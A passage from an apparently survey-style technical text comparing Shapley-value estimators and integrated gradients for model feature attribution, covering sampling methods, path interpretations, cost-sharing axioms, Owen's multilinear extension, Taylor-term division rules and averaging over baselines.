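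Theorists have since closed much of the gap between the two samplers. Musco and Witter note in a revised version of their paper that Tyler Chen and colleagues proved comparable guarantees for Kernel SHAP in 2025. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) splits the error into a leading term and a remainder. It shows that if the model's outputs are bounded and the leading term has its usual size, the remainder stays under control with on the order of $n\log^4 n$ queries for Kernel SHAP and $n\log^2 n$ for Leverage SHAP.

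For the unbiased version of Kernel SHAP, *Adalina* (2026) finds no theoretical advantage for leverage scores. Both ways of sampling need at most on the order of $n\log n/\epsilon^2$ queries to bring the error of the whole list of Shapley values below $\epsilon$, and the proven constant is nine times larger with leverage scores. The paper's own estimator removes the factor $\log n$. These are all upper bounds, so a smaller bound doesn't prove that a method is better in practice. The measured errors are stronger evidence of practical performance, and they favour Leverage SHAP.

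### Replacing the linear function

If poor linear fits cause the error, a more flexible function might reduce it. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) describes Kernel SHAP as one case of a general method that fits a simple surrogate to the sampled outputs, then computes the surrogate's Shapley values exactly. A linear surrogate's Shapley values are its coefficients. A surrogate of the wrong shape can have the wrong Shapley values no matter how many queries the user makes. Linear regression avoids this problem because the kernel theorem guarantees the right coefficients even when the fit is bad.

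*PolySHAP* extends the guarantee to polynomials, which include products of features. Pairing already accounts for products of two features, so *PolySHAP* improves on paired Kernel SHAP only once it includes products of three. With 60 features, there are 34,220 such products, and the computation needed for the regression grows with the square of the number of terms. With about 60 or more features, *PolySHAP* can therefore include only a few of these products, and the improvement shrinks.

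Tree-based surrogates can represent more complicated interactions, but no version of the kernel theorem covers them. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) uses the linearity of Shapley values instead. The model's Shapley values are the surrogate's plus those of the surrogate's errors, so one can compute the surrogate's exactly and estimate the rest by sampling. With a linear surrogate, this performs about as well as Leverage SHAP. With trees and many queries, its error can be several orders of magnitude lower if the trees approximate the value function well.

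Almost all of these estimators choose their masks without using the model's outputs. *ShapleyOG* (2026) points out that the usual sampling schemes are fixed in advance and treat all features alike, so a mask's probability of being drawn can depend only on its size. A user who learns from the first hundred queries that two features interact strongly cannot direct the next hundred towards them. *ShapleyOG* proposes an adaptive estimator whose surrogate is a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions.

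## Shapley values and integrated gradients as different paths from baseline to input

Kernel SHAP and its successors use the model's outputs only at the corners of the box between the baseline $x'$ and the input $x$, whereas IG uses the model's gradients inside the box. The two approaches are easier to compare as paths from $x'$ to $x$. Baseline Shapley averages over paths along the edges of the box, and IG follows the diagonal.

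### Edges and diagonal

Take any path $\gamma(t)$ that starts at $x'$ when $t=0$, ends at $x$ when $t=1$ and never moves a feature back towards its baseline value. Along the way, each feature earns credit at a rate equal to its slope times its speed:

$$A_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt.$$

Sundararajan and colleagues call attributions of this form path methods. The chain-rule argument behind IG's sum rule applies to every path, so all path methods divide the same total, $f(x)-f(x')$, among the features, but in different proportions. Along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$, feature $i$ changes at the constant rate $x_i-x'_i$, and the formula becomes IG.

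Only one feature changes along an edge of the box, so the integral is the change in output from one corner to the next, which is that feature's marginal contribution. Each ordering of the features gives a walk along $n$ edges from baseline to input, and Baseline Shapley averages each feature's marginal contribution over all $n!$ walks.

The units of the features don't affect either method's attributions. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) rescales every feature to run from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, which turns the box into a unit cube, and notes that IG stays the same by the chain rule. Baseline Shapley also stays the same because the outputs at the corners do not change.

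With two features, one can work out exactly how far the methods differ. Suppose both features increase, with $x_1$ on the horizontal axis. One edge walk goes right and then up, the other goes up and then right, and the diagonal runs between them. On the walk that goes up first, $x_2$ rises while $x_1$ is still at its baseline value. On the diagonal, $x_1$ has already risen part of the way by the time $x_2$ reaches any given height. The slope for $x_2$ may therefore differ between the two paths, and the difference is the mixed derivative $\partial^2 f/\partial x_1\partial x_2$ added up over the horizontal gap between them. Over the whole climb, the diagonal gives $x_2$ more credit than this walk does by the integral of the mixed derivative over the triangle above the diagonal. Compared with the other walk, it gives $x_2$ less credit by the integral over the triangle below. Averaging the two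 comparisons gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_2-\phi_2=\tfrac12\left(\iint_{\text{above}}\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_1\partial x_2}-\iint_{\text{below}}\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_1\partial x_2}\right).$$

Sun and Sundararajan (2011) derive the two triangle integrals from Stokes' theorem in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*. The mixed derivative measures interaction, which is how much one feature's slope depends on the other feature. So the methods disagree when the interaction is stronger on one side of the diagonal than on the other.

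For the earlier example $x_1x_2^2$, from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the mixed derivative is $2x_2$, which is larger near the top of the square. It integrates to 2/3 above the diagonal and 1/3 below, and half the difference is 1/6. Baseline Shapley gives $x_2$ a share of 1/2, so IG gives it $1/2+1/6=2/3$, as before.

If the mixed derivative is constant, the triangles cancel and the methods agree. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) points out that, in this case, any two paths that enclose equal areas on opposite sides of the diagonal average to the Shapley value, just as the edge walks do.

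### Splitting each feature into small steps

Baseline Shapley switches each feature from its baseline value to its input value in a single step. If each feature instead changes in $m$ equal steps, and each step counts as a separate player, $n$ features give $nm$ players. A feature's attribution is then the sum of its steps' Shapley values. With $m=1$ this is Baseline Shapley. Sundararajan and Najmi describe how it approaches IG as $m$ grows, if $f$ is smooth. Sun and Sundararajan had sketched the same argument nine years earlier.

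Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, give a proof, which runs as follows:

1. Put all $nm$ steps in a random order. This is a random walk through a fine grid inside the box.
2. When a fraction $t$ of all the steps has been taken, each feature has taken roughly a fraction $t$ of its own steps, as in a well-shuffled deck where every suit runs down at about the same rate. The walk therefore stays close to the diagonal. By their bound, the chance that a given feature ever strays from the overall progress by more than $\epsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2m\epsilon^2}$. For 1,000 steps and a deviation of 5 percentage points, that is about 1.3%.
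3. A single step of feature $i$ changes the output by about $(x_i-x'_i)/m$ times the slope at that point. If the slopes are continuous, the slope at the nearest point of the diagonal is almost the same.
4. Adding up the $m$ steps of feature $i$ gives a sum that converges to the integral in the definition of IG.

They prove the limit for each interaction between features separately. What remains of $f$ is additive, and there the two methods agree anyway.

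For $x_1x_2^2$, the share of $x_1$ with $m$ steps per feature is $1/3+1/(6m)$. This is 1/2 for $m=1$ and 0.35 for $m=10$, and it approaches 1/3 as $m$ grows.

The proof requires continuous slopes, but the construction only needs model outputs, so it also works for tree models. Suppose a model outputs 1 if $x_1>0.3$ and $x_2>0.6$, and 0 otherwise, and we again go from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. IG gives both features zero, as it does on any tree model. Baseline Shapley gives each feature 1/2. On a fine grid, nearly every walk takes $x_1$ past 0.3 well before $x_2$ passes 0.6, so almost all the credit goes to $x_2$, the feature that crosses its threshold last.

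Belahcen and Mussard recommend starting with about ten steps per feature for tree models. They applied the method to a credit dataset to explain the rise in score between a rejected applicant and a modified version of the same applicant that would be accepted. The finer grid changed the ranking of the features in 17 of 138 cases. In one example from a heart disease dataset, it changed cholesterol's share in a three-way interaction from 0.0034 to −0.0044. They describe the original Shapley result as an error that their method corrects. That description assumes the diagonal is the right path, which is what someone choosing between the two methods has to decide. The credit experiment shows that the choice of path can change a ranking on real data, though it usually didn't in that dataset.

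### The cost-sharing ancestry

Baseline Shapley and IG both have counterparts in the economics of cost sharing, where the cost function corresponds to the model, the agents' demands to the input, and zero demand to the baseline.

Baseline Shapley generalises the Shapley–Shubik method, which treats each agent's whole demand as one player. IG generalises the Aumann–Shapley method. Aumann and Shapley's book covers games with a continuum of players, none of whom matters individually. In cost sharing, the method treats every small unit of demand as a player and charges each agent for all of their units. This is the limit of the small-step construction. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) uses the same limit to explain neural operators, which are networks whose input is a function sampled on a grid. As the grid gets finer, the Shapley values of its cells converge to the Aumann–Shapley value, which justifies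 training one explainer on grids of several resolutions.

Moulin (2002), in *Axiomatic cost and surplus sharing*, connects these methods to rationing, where supply can meet only part of the total demand. Proportional rationing gives every agent the same fraction of what they asked for. This allocation is a point on the diagonal and corresponds to Aumann–Shapley. Random priority serves the agents one after another in random order. This is a walk along the edges and corresponds to Shapley–Shubik.

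*Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus* (Friedman and Moulin, 1999) compares the two with a third method, serial cost sharing. Its path raises all demands by equal amounts until the smallest is met, then continues with the rest. This path depends on the units, so it makes little sense for features such as age and income.

### Owen's extension: the Shapley value as IG of another function

The Shapley value becomes IG when features move from baseline to input in small steps. Conversely, Guillermo Owen showed in 1972 that every Shapley value is IG applied to a different function.

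Let feature $i$ be present with probability $p_i$, independently of the others, and let $F(p)$ be the expected value of $v(S)$ for the random set $S$ of present features:

$$F(p)=\sum_{S\subseteq N}v(S)\prod_{j\in S}p_j\prod_{j\notin S}(1-p_j).$$

If every $p_i$ is 0 or 1, there is no randomness and $F$ equals $v$, so $F$ matches the value function at the corners of the unit cube and fills in the interior. Owen called it the multilinear extension. To find its slope for $p_i$, separate the cases where feature $i$ is present and absent. With $S$ now the random set of other features that are present,

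$$F(p)=p_i\,\mathbb E\big[v(S\cup\{i\})\big]+(1-p_i)\,\mathbb E\big[v(S)\big],\qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial p_i}=\mathbb E\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The slope is the expected marginal contribution of feature $i$. Now apply IG to $F$, with all zeros as the baseline and all ones as the input. On the diagonal every $p_j$ equals $t$, so a particular set $S$ has probability $t^{|S|}(1-t)^{n-1-|S|}$, and

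$$\mathrm{IG}_i(F)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]\int_0^1t^{|S|}(1-t)^{n-1-|S|}\,dt.$$

The integral is a standard one and equals $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!/n!$. These are the weights in the subset form of the Shapley value, so $\mathrm{IG}_i(F)=\phi_i$.

We can also see this without computing the integral. Suppose each feature arrives independently at a random time, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so that all orders of arrival are equally likely. If feature $i$ arrives at time $t$, each other feature has already arrived with probability $t$. Averaging feature $i$'s marginal contribution over $t$ therefore gives its Shapley value.

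Owen's result holds for any value function, including those of tree models, because $F$ is a polynomial even when $f$ is not smooth. It also provides a way to estimate Shapley values. *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (2020) steps $t$ from 0 to 1, draws random masks at each step that include each feature with probability $t$, and averages the marginal contributions. The integral over $t$ is easy because the slope along the diagonal is a polynomial in $t$ of degree at most $n-1$. The queries are needed to estimate the expectation at each $t$. When there are few enough features to use every set, the formula is exact, and *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* computes its exact Shapley values this way. Taking the slope at $t=1/2$ instead of integrating gives the Banzhaf value.

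### When the two methods agree

Baseline Shapley gives the same attributions as IG applied to $F$ instead of $f$. After rescaling the box to the unit cube, $F$ and $f$ have the same values at the corners, so the two methods can disagree only because the functions differ inside the cube. For $x_1x_2^2$ on the unit square, the corner outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so $F(p)=p_1p_2$. IG on $F$ gives 1/2 and 1/2, which are the Baseline Shapley values of $x_1x_2^2$.

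Now suppose $f$ is linear in each feature separately, meaning that it is a straight line in any one feature when the others stay fixed. Products of different features and sums of such products qualify, but $x_2^2$ doesn't. The corner values determine such a function completely, because one can interpolate along one feature at a time. $F$ is also linear in each $p_i$ and has the same corner values, so $F$ and $f$ are the same function on the box, and IG and Baseline Shapley give the same attributions. They still agree if any sum of one-feature functions is added to $f$, since both methods are linear and agree on additive models.

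Sun and Sundararajan illustrate this class with a company that buys a part from abroad. Its spending is the amount bought, times the price in foreign currency, times the exchange rate. The amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Multiplying each change by the slope at the new values gives credits that add up to far too much. IG and Baseline Shapley both give the second row:

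| | Amount | Price | Exchange rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope at the new values times change | 18 | 82.5 | 30 | 130.5 |
| IG and Baseline Shapley | 8.6 | 62.3 | 15.1 | 86 |

They also prove the converse, that if IG and Baseline Shapley agree for every baseline and input, then $f$ must be the sum of an additive function and a function that is linear in each feature separately. Agreement at particular points isn't enough, because the methods can coincide there for other reasons. For example, on $(x_1+x_2)^3$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, both methods give 4 to each feature by symmetry.

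The choice of path generally matters less for functions that are linear in each feature separately. Sun and Sundararajan show that, for these functions, any path method, even one with a curved path, gives the same attributions as some weighted average of edge walks. Exact attributions are also fast to compute if the formula is known. A sum of $N$ products takes on the order of $n^2N$ operations per feature, instead of the $2^n$ queries that Baseline Shapley needs in general. Neural networks generally aren't linear in each feature separately, but accounting formulas like the one above often are.

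### Two functions on which they differ

Take the function $(x_1+x_2)^3$ again, but with the input at $(5,1)$. The output rises from 0 to 216.

For Baseline Shapley, switching on $x_1$ first raises the output from 0 to 125, and switching it on second raises the output from 1 to 216. The contributions of $x_1$ are therefore 125 and 215, which average 170. The contributions of $x_2$ are 1 and 91, which average 46.

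For integrated gradients, both slopes equal $3(x_1+x_2)^2$. At the point $(5\alpha,\alpha)$ this is $108\alpha^2$, which averages to 36 over the line. Multiplying by the changes of 5 in $x_1$ and 1 in $x_2$ gives attributions of 180 and 36.

The second function is $\min(x_1,x_2)$, which rises from 0 to 1 between the same baseline and input. On the diagonal, $x_2$ is smaller than $x_1$ everywhere after the start, so the slope is 0 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, and IG gives $(0,1)$. The corner outputs are $f(0,0)=f(5,0)=f(0,1)=0$ and $f(5,1)=1$. Whichever feature changes second gets the full 1, so Baseline Shapley, which averages over both orders, gives $(1/2,1/2)$.

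Sundararajan and Najmi give different Baseline Shapley values for this example, 2.5 for $x_1$ and −1.5 for $x_2$, and interpret them as $x_1$ tending to raise the minimum and $x_2$ tending to lower it. These values are wrong for the zero baseline they specify. They follow only if an absent feature is left out of the minimum, so that the output is 5 with $x_1$ alone and 1 with $x_2$ alone. Then $x_1$ gets the average of $5-0$ and $1-1$, which is 2.5, and $x_2$ gets the average of $1-0$ and $1-5$, which is −1.5. With a zero baseline, neither value can be negative, because raising a feature never lowers the minimum. The 2017 paper by Sundararajan and colleagues gives the correct result for the same function at $(1,3)$, where Shapley–Shubik assigns 1/2 to each feature and IG assigns everything to the smaller one.

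IG's answer makes sense if the question is which feature limits the output, but it is unstable. IG gives all the credit to $x_2$ at $(1.01,1)$ and all of it to $x_1$ at $(1,1.01)$. At $(1,1)$, IG is undefined because the line runs along the kink. Baseline Shapley splits the credit equally in all three cases.

### Demand monotonicity against proportionality

Both methods satisfy the four rules and are independent of units. Distinguishing them requires a further axiom, and Sundararajan and Najmi take one for each method from the cost-sharing literature.

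*Demand monotonicity* requires that if increasing a feature never lowers the output, raising its value in the input, with everything else fixed, does not reduce its attribution. Baseline Shapley satisfies this because none of the feature's marginal contributions can shrink. IG doesn't, as the minimum shows. At $(0.5,1)$ IG gives $x_1$ all of the output, which is 0.5, but raising $x_1$ to 5 reduces its attribution to 0. The same thing happens with $x_1x_2/(x_1+x_2)$, which has no kink at these inputs. Chen (2023) works out this counterexample, due to Friedman and Moulin, in *Can I Trust the Explanations?*. Going from $(1,1)$ to $(3,1)$ raises the output from 1/2 to 3/4, but IG's attribution for $x_1$ falls from 1/4 to 3/16. Raising $x_1$ changes the direction of the diagonal, so IG measures slopes at different points. Baseline Shapley still follows the same edges in the $x_1$ direction, only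 further.

*Proportionality* requires attributions to be proportional to the feature values when the model depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. IG satisfies this because the slopes are equal for all features. In the example above, IG divides 216 in the ratio 5 to 1, while Baseline Shapley violates proportionality by assigning 170 and 46.

Sundararajan and Najmi consider methods that satisfy linearity, the dummy rule, symmetry and independence from units. They report that, apart from some technical conditions, adding demand monotonicity leaves only Baseline Shapley, while adding proportionality leaves only IG. The working-paper version of Friedman and Moulin (1995) had already made this distinction for cost sharing. No method satisfies all of these properties, so a user has to give up either demand monotonicity or proportionality.

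Whether to give up proportionality or demand monotonicity depends on the features. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, defend proportionality with the example of investors in the same fund. If the return depends only on the total invested, each dollar should earn the same. They concede that the axiom looks more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models. It fits a model that adds up an applicant's income from several jobs, but doesn't apply to one that combines income with age. Demand monotonicity is directly useful in credit scoring, where a lender would struggle to explain why one more missed payment made missed payments count for less.

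Chen found a case from the same field that favours IG. Let $x_1$ be the number of payments more than two months late and $x_2$ the number between one and two months late, and suppose the risk score is $\log(1+10x_1+9x_2)$. A longer delay always adds more risk. For an applicant with four long delays and one short one, and a baseline of zero, the attributions are:

| | Long delays, total | Short delay, total | Per long delay | Per short delay |
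|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley | 2.66 | 1.25 | 0.67 | 1.25 |
| IG | 3.19 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

Baseline Shapley makes a short delay look almost twice as serious as a long one because the score flattens as delays accumulate, and half of the orderings add the short delay first, where the curve is steepest. IG ranks the delays correctly because the slope for $x_1$ is larger at every point on the line. Chen observed the same reversal in a network trained on real credit data and built so that longer delays always count for more.

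IG can therefore be used to test models. If IG's attribution per payment is lower for the longer delay, the model must violate the expected order somewhere on the line. Chen used this test to detect a violation in an unconstrained network. The same pattern under Baseline Shapley would not have proved that the model violated the order. One drawback of IG is that the line passes through inputs that no applicant has, such as 1.5 late payments.

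### The axioms that single out IG

The uniqueness claims for IG have been disputed. Sundararajan and colleagues stated in 2017 that IG is the only single-path method that preserves symmetry. Lerma and Lucas refuted this in 2021 by pointing out that symmetry only constrains features that share the same baseline value and share the same input value, so a method can take the straight line in those cases and a curved path in all others. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn then criticised the 2020 proof based on proportionality, which turns each attribution problem into a pair of cost-sharing problems. They argued that results about cost sharing do not carry over to models so easily.

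Lundstrom and Razaviyayn rebuilt the theory in 2025. They start from the sum rule, linearity, the dummy rule and one more condition, *non-decreasing positivity*: if the output never falls on any path that moves each feature steadily from baseline to input, no attribution may be negative. For functions with convergent power series, every method that satisfies these four conditions is a weighted average of path methods. Baseline Shapley and IG both qualify, as do infinitely many others. Four different sets of conditions leave only IG:

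| Conditions that together leave only IG | Where Baseline Shapley fails |
|---|---|
| A single path, symmetry, independence from units | It averages $n!$ paths |
| Sum rule, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, independence from units, proportionality | Proportionality |
| Sum rule, linearity, dummy rule, symmetric monotonicity | Symmetric monotonicity |
| A fixed rule for dividing products of powers, and continuity when polynomials approximate $f$ | The rule for products |

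The first set closes the loophole from 2021. Independence from units means that any box can be rescaled to the unit cube, so the path must have the same shape in every box. In the unit cube, every feature starts at 0 and ends at 1, so symmetry applies to every pair of features and forces the path onto the diagonal.

*Symmetric monotonicity*, in the third set, compares attributions per unit of change. If one feature's slope is at least as large as another's throughout the box, its attribution per unit must be at least as large too, even if the two features belong to different models. Baseline Shapley violates this condition in the case of Chen's late payments, which involves a single model.

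The first three results also hold for networks with ReLUs, a common activation function with a kink at zero, wherever IG exists. For these networks, the third result requires either non-decreasing positivity or a version of symmetric monotonicity that allows for kinks. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also proved that if each ReLU is replaced with a smooth approximation, the IG attributions converge to those of the original network as the approximation improves, provided the line from baseline to input does not run along a kink.

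They recommend IG where its distinctive axioms suit the application, but doubt that a single best method exists. Unlike some earlier papers, theirs does not present uniqueness as proof that IG is the best method. Wanting each unit of a feature treated equally is a reason to choose IG, while needing attributions to rise with the feature is a reason to choose Baseline Shapley.

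## Power-series expansions and averaging over baselines

IG and Baseline Shapley agree on additive models, so any disagreement between them must come from interactions between features. To compare the methods on simpler terms, we can often expand a smooth model into a power series, which is a sum of products of powers such as $5x_1$, $x_1^2x_2$ and $x_1x_2x_3$. Both methods are linear, so if we know how each one divides a single term among the features, we can add up the shares to get its attributions for the whole model.

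### Dividing a single term

Write $\Delta_i=x_i-x'_i$ for the change in feature $i$. A Taylor series around the baseline starts with the constant $f(x')$, and at the input every later term has the form

$$T=c\,\Delta_1^{k_1}\Delta_2^{k_2}\cdots\Delta_n^{k_n},$$

where $c$ comes from a derivative of $f$ at the baseline. Let $s$ be the number of features that actually appear in the term, meaning those with $k_i>0$, and let $K=k_1+\dots+k_n$ be the total degree.

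Baseline Shapley divides the term equally among its $s$ features. The term is zero while any of them is still at the baseline, so in every ordering it changes from 0 to $T$ when the last of them moves to its input value. Each feature is last in the same number of orderings, so it gets $T/s$.

IG divides it in proportion to the powers. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line, every change is $\alpha\Delta_i$ and the term equals $\alpha^K T$. The slope for feature $i$ at that point, multiplied by $\Delta_i$, is $k_i\alpha^{K-1}T$. Integrating over $\alpha$ gives

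$$\int_0^1 k_i\,\alpha^{K-1}\,T\,d\alpha=\frac{k_i}{K}\,T.$$

Gradient times input is a simpler method that multiplies each feature's slope at the input by its change from a baseline that is usually zero. It amounts to setting $\alpha=1$ instead of integrating, so feature $i$ gets $k_iT$. These shares sum to $KT$, which breaks the sum rule unless the degree $K$ is 1.

For $x_1^2x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, where the output rises from 0 to 1, the three rules give:

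| Method | Share of feature $i$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley | $1/s$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| IG | $k_i/K$ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | $k_i$ | 2 | 1 | 3 |

On a single term, gradient times input is $K$ times IG, so it ranks the features the same way. This is also true of a model whose terms all have the same degree. Scaling the input of a ReLU network without bias terms by any positive factor scales its output by the same factor, so its gradient is constant along the path from the zero baseline to the input, and gradient times input equals IG. When the terms differ in degree, gradient times input inflates the high-degree terms most. For $2x_1+x_2^3$ at $(1,1)$, IG gives $(2,1)$ and gradient times input gives $(2,3)$, which reverses the ranking.

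Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, argue for IG with a more extreme product, $x_1^{100}x_2$. When both features rise from a baseline of 0 to 2, the output is $2^{101}$. Baseline Shapley gives each feature half of this, while IG gives $x_1$ 100/101 of it. They consider IG's split much more equitable because almost all of the output comes from the factor $x_1^{100}=2^{100}$.

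That argument depends on the size of the changes, but IG's shares don't. If $x_1$ rises by 1 and $x_2$ by a million, the factor $x_1^{100}$ is 1 and the output is a million, yet IG gives $x_1$ a share of 100/101. The powers measure sensitivity to proportional changes. A small percentage increase in $x_1$ raises the output about 100 times as much as the same percentage increase in $x_2$. Baseline Shapley gives the features equal shares because the output is zero if either one stays at its baseline.

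### From single terms to whole models

The division rules explain the earlier results for $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at the input $(5,1)$, where $x_1$ got 170 under Baseline Shapley and 180 under IG. Expanding the cube gives four terms:

| Term | Value at $(5,1)$ | Baseline Shapley's share for $x_1$ | IG's share for $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1^3$ | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| $3x_1^2x_2$ | 75 | 37.5 | 50 |
| $3x_1x_2^2$ | 15 | 7.5 | 5 |
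| $x_2^3$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 216 | 170 | 180 |

Baseline Shapley doesn't need the individual terms. It only needs the combined value of all terms that involve exactly the same features, because it divides all of them equally. For two features that value is

$$f(x_1,x_2)-f(x_1,x'_2)-f(x'_1,x_2)+f(x'_1,x'_2),$$

which uses only the four corners of the box. It is 90 in this example, the sum of 75 and 15. Game theorists call this quantity the Harsanyi dividend, after the economist John Harsanyi, who noticed in 1963 that the Shapley value divides it equally among the members of the set.

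Lundstrom and Razaviyayn extend the idea from sets to functions. They define a pure interaction as a function that varies in exactly the features of one set and is zero whenever any of them is at its baseline value. Every function on the box, even one that is not smooth, is a constant plus a unique sum of pure interactions, one for each set of features. For $a+bx_1^2+c\sin x_2+dx_1x_2^2$ with a zero baseline, the constant is $a$ and the pure interactions are $bx_1^2$, $c\sin x_2$ and $dx_1x_2^2$. The Shapley value is the only linear method that divides each pure interaction equally among its features.

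The dividends don't determine IG's attributions. The function $x_1^2x_2-x_1x_2^2$ is zero at all four corners of the unit square, so its dividends are all zero and Baseline Shapley gives $(0,0)$. IG divides each term separately, giving $x_1$ 2/3 of $x_1^2x_2$ and 1/3 of $-x_1x_2^2$, so the attributions are $(1/3,-1/3)$. They are nonzero because the partial derivatives of the two terms don't cancel along the diagonal, even though the terms themselves do.

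Conversely, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that a rule for dividing products of powers determines a whole method, provided the method is linear and its attributions for the Taylor polynomials of $f$ converge to its attributions for $f$. The shares $k_i/K$ give IG. Their theorem covers analytic functions, which include networks built from smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid but not ReLU networks, which again need a smooth approximation.

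They also state that the Taylor series of an analytic function converges over the whole box, which isn't always true. The sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-u})$ is analytic everywhere, but its series around $u=0$ converges only for $|u|<\pi$. The shares $k_i/K$ still determine IG even where it can't be computed from the Taylor series, because other polynomials can approximate a smooth function and its slopes over the whole box. As these approximations improve, their IG attributions approach those of the function.

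### Fourteen methods as division rules

*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) uses the same approach to compare a much larger group of methods. Its first version, *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020), covered seven.

They sort the terms into two kinds. An independent effect involves one feature, like $x_1$ or $x_1^3$, and an interaction effect involves several. In their example, a model scores whether a photograph shows a study room, using inputs that are 1 if an object is present and 0 if it is absent:

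$$f=3\,x_{\text{book}}+2\,x_{\text{desk}}\,x_{\text{lamp}}\,x_{\text{book}}.$$

The book has an independent effect of 3, and the three objects have an interaction effect of 2. If all three are present, the book's Shapley value is $3+2/3$. Occlusion replaces one feature with its baseline value and records the drop in output. It assigns the book 5, because removing the book also removes the whole interaction.

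Deng and colleagues show that each of the fourteen methods adds up shares of these effects, and they propose three principles for dividing them fairly:

1. Low approximation error: the attributions account for almost all of the terms in the expansion.
2. No allocation to unrelated features: a term goes only to the features that appear in it.
3. Complete allocation: the shares of each term add up to the whole term.

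Six of the methods satisfy all three principles:

| Method | How it divides a term | Principles it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, Deep SHAP | Equally | None |
| IG, DeepLIFT (Rescale rule) | In proportion to the powers | None |
| Expected gradients | Like IG, averaged over baselines | None |
| DeepLIFT (RevealCancel rule) | By powers, after separating positive from negative inputs | None |
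| Occlusion of single features, prediction difference | The whole term to every feature in it | Complete allocation |
| Occlusion of patches | The whole term to every pixel of each patch it involves | Complete allocation, no unrelated features |
| LRP-αβ, Deep Taylor | Partly to features outside the term | No unrelated features |
| Gradient times input, LRP-ε, Grad-CAM | First-order terms only | Low approximation error |

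Prediction difference is occlusion averaged over several replacement values. LRP-ε and LRP-αβ are two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, and Deep Taylor is a special case of LRP-αβ. Grad-CAM applies gradients to the feature maps of a convolutional layer. LIME is not among the fourteen methods, but with its default image weights it gave results close to those of occlusion in the earlier two-feature example.

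Deng and colleagues expand gradient times input around the input, but they expand the Shapley value and IG around the baseline. This is why the entry for gradient times input seems to disagree with the previous table, where its shares added up to three times the term. In the expansion around the input, gradient times input is the first-order part of the series and ignores the rest. For $x_1^2x_2$ at $(1,1)$, the first-order part is 3 and the ignored terms add up to −2. In an expansion around the baseline, the same method counts every term $K$ times, which breaks complete allocation. The method fails a principle with either expansion, but the rows of the table aren't strictly comparable because they use different expansion points.

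The results for DeepLIFT, Deep SHAP, LRP-αβ and Deep Taylor are also narrower than they appear in the table, because they cover only one layer of a network. A single neuron applies an activation function to a weighted sum of its inputs. Along the straight line from baseline to input, the output's slope with respect to each input is proportional to that input's weight $w_i$, so IG divides the change in output in proportion to $w_i\Delta_i$. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule does the same, so the two methods agree exactly on a single neuron. They can differ once DeepLIFT chains its rule through several layers. Similarly, Deep SHAP has the Shapley value's formula in the table, but its attributions for a whole network can depend on how the network's arithmetic is arranged.

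The three principles can rule out some methods, but they don't help in choosing between IG and the Shapley value. The last two amount to the sum rule and the dummy rule applied to each term. Even the method with a single fixed ordering of the features satisfies all three, since it gives every term to whichever of its features comes last. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a method can follow the principles without being ideal.

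They do offer one reason to prefer the Shapley value on images: IG tends to give brighter pixels more of an interaction. Brightness doesn't affect how IG divides a single term, but it does affect the total across terms, as in the expansion of $(x_1+x_2)^3$. Since $x_1$ has the larger value, the interaction term with the higher power of $x_1$ is larger, and IG gives $x_1$ 55 of the 90 units of interaction. Whether this is a bias depends on whether a brighter pixel really did more to produce the output.

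To check their formulas, Deng and colleagues computed the first- and second-order terms for a small sigmoid network that recognises handwritten digits, and compared the resulting attributions with the actual ones. The average error was below 3% for the seven methods they tested, with 0.8% for IG and 1.2% for the Shapley value. But the baseline was a copy of the input with random noise added, and the higher-order terms shrink quickly when the baseline is close to the input, so these small errors may not hold for a distant baseline such as a black image. They also compared the methods on two existing quality measures. Those that satisfy all three principles were usually better at predicting how the output changes under perturbations, and slightly better on average at locating objects in photographs.

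### Averaging over baselines

Every term in the series depends on the baseline, and a single baseline can give zero attribution to a feature the model uses. With a black image as the baseline, a black pixel has $\Delta_i=0$ and gets zero from both IG and Baseline Shapley, even if the model recognised the object by its black parts. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, address this by averaging over many baselines. Idé and Abe give another reason to do so, which is that data with several clusters may have no natural default value.

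Expected integrated gradients, or expected IG, is the average of IG over baselines $X$ drawn from a distribution, usually the training data:

$$\mathrm{EIG}_i(x)=\mathbb E_{X}\big[\mathrm{IG}_i(x\mid X)\big].$$

For each baseline, the IG attributions add up to $f(x)-f(X)$. Averaging gives the sum rule

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\mathrm{EIG}_i(x)=f(x)-\mathbb E[f(X)].$$

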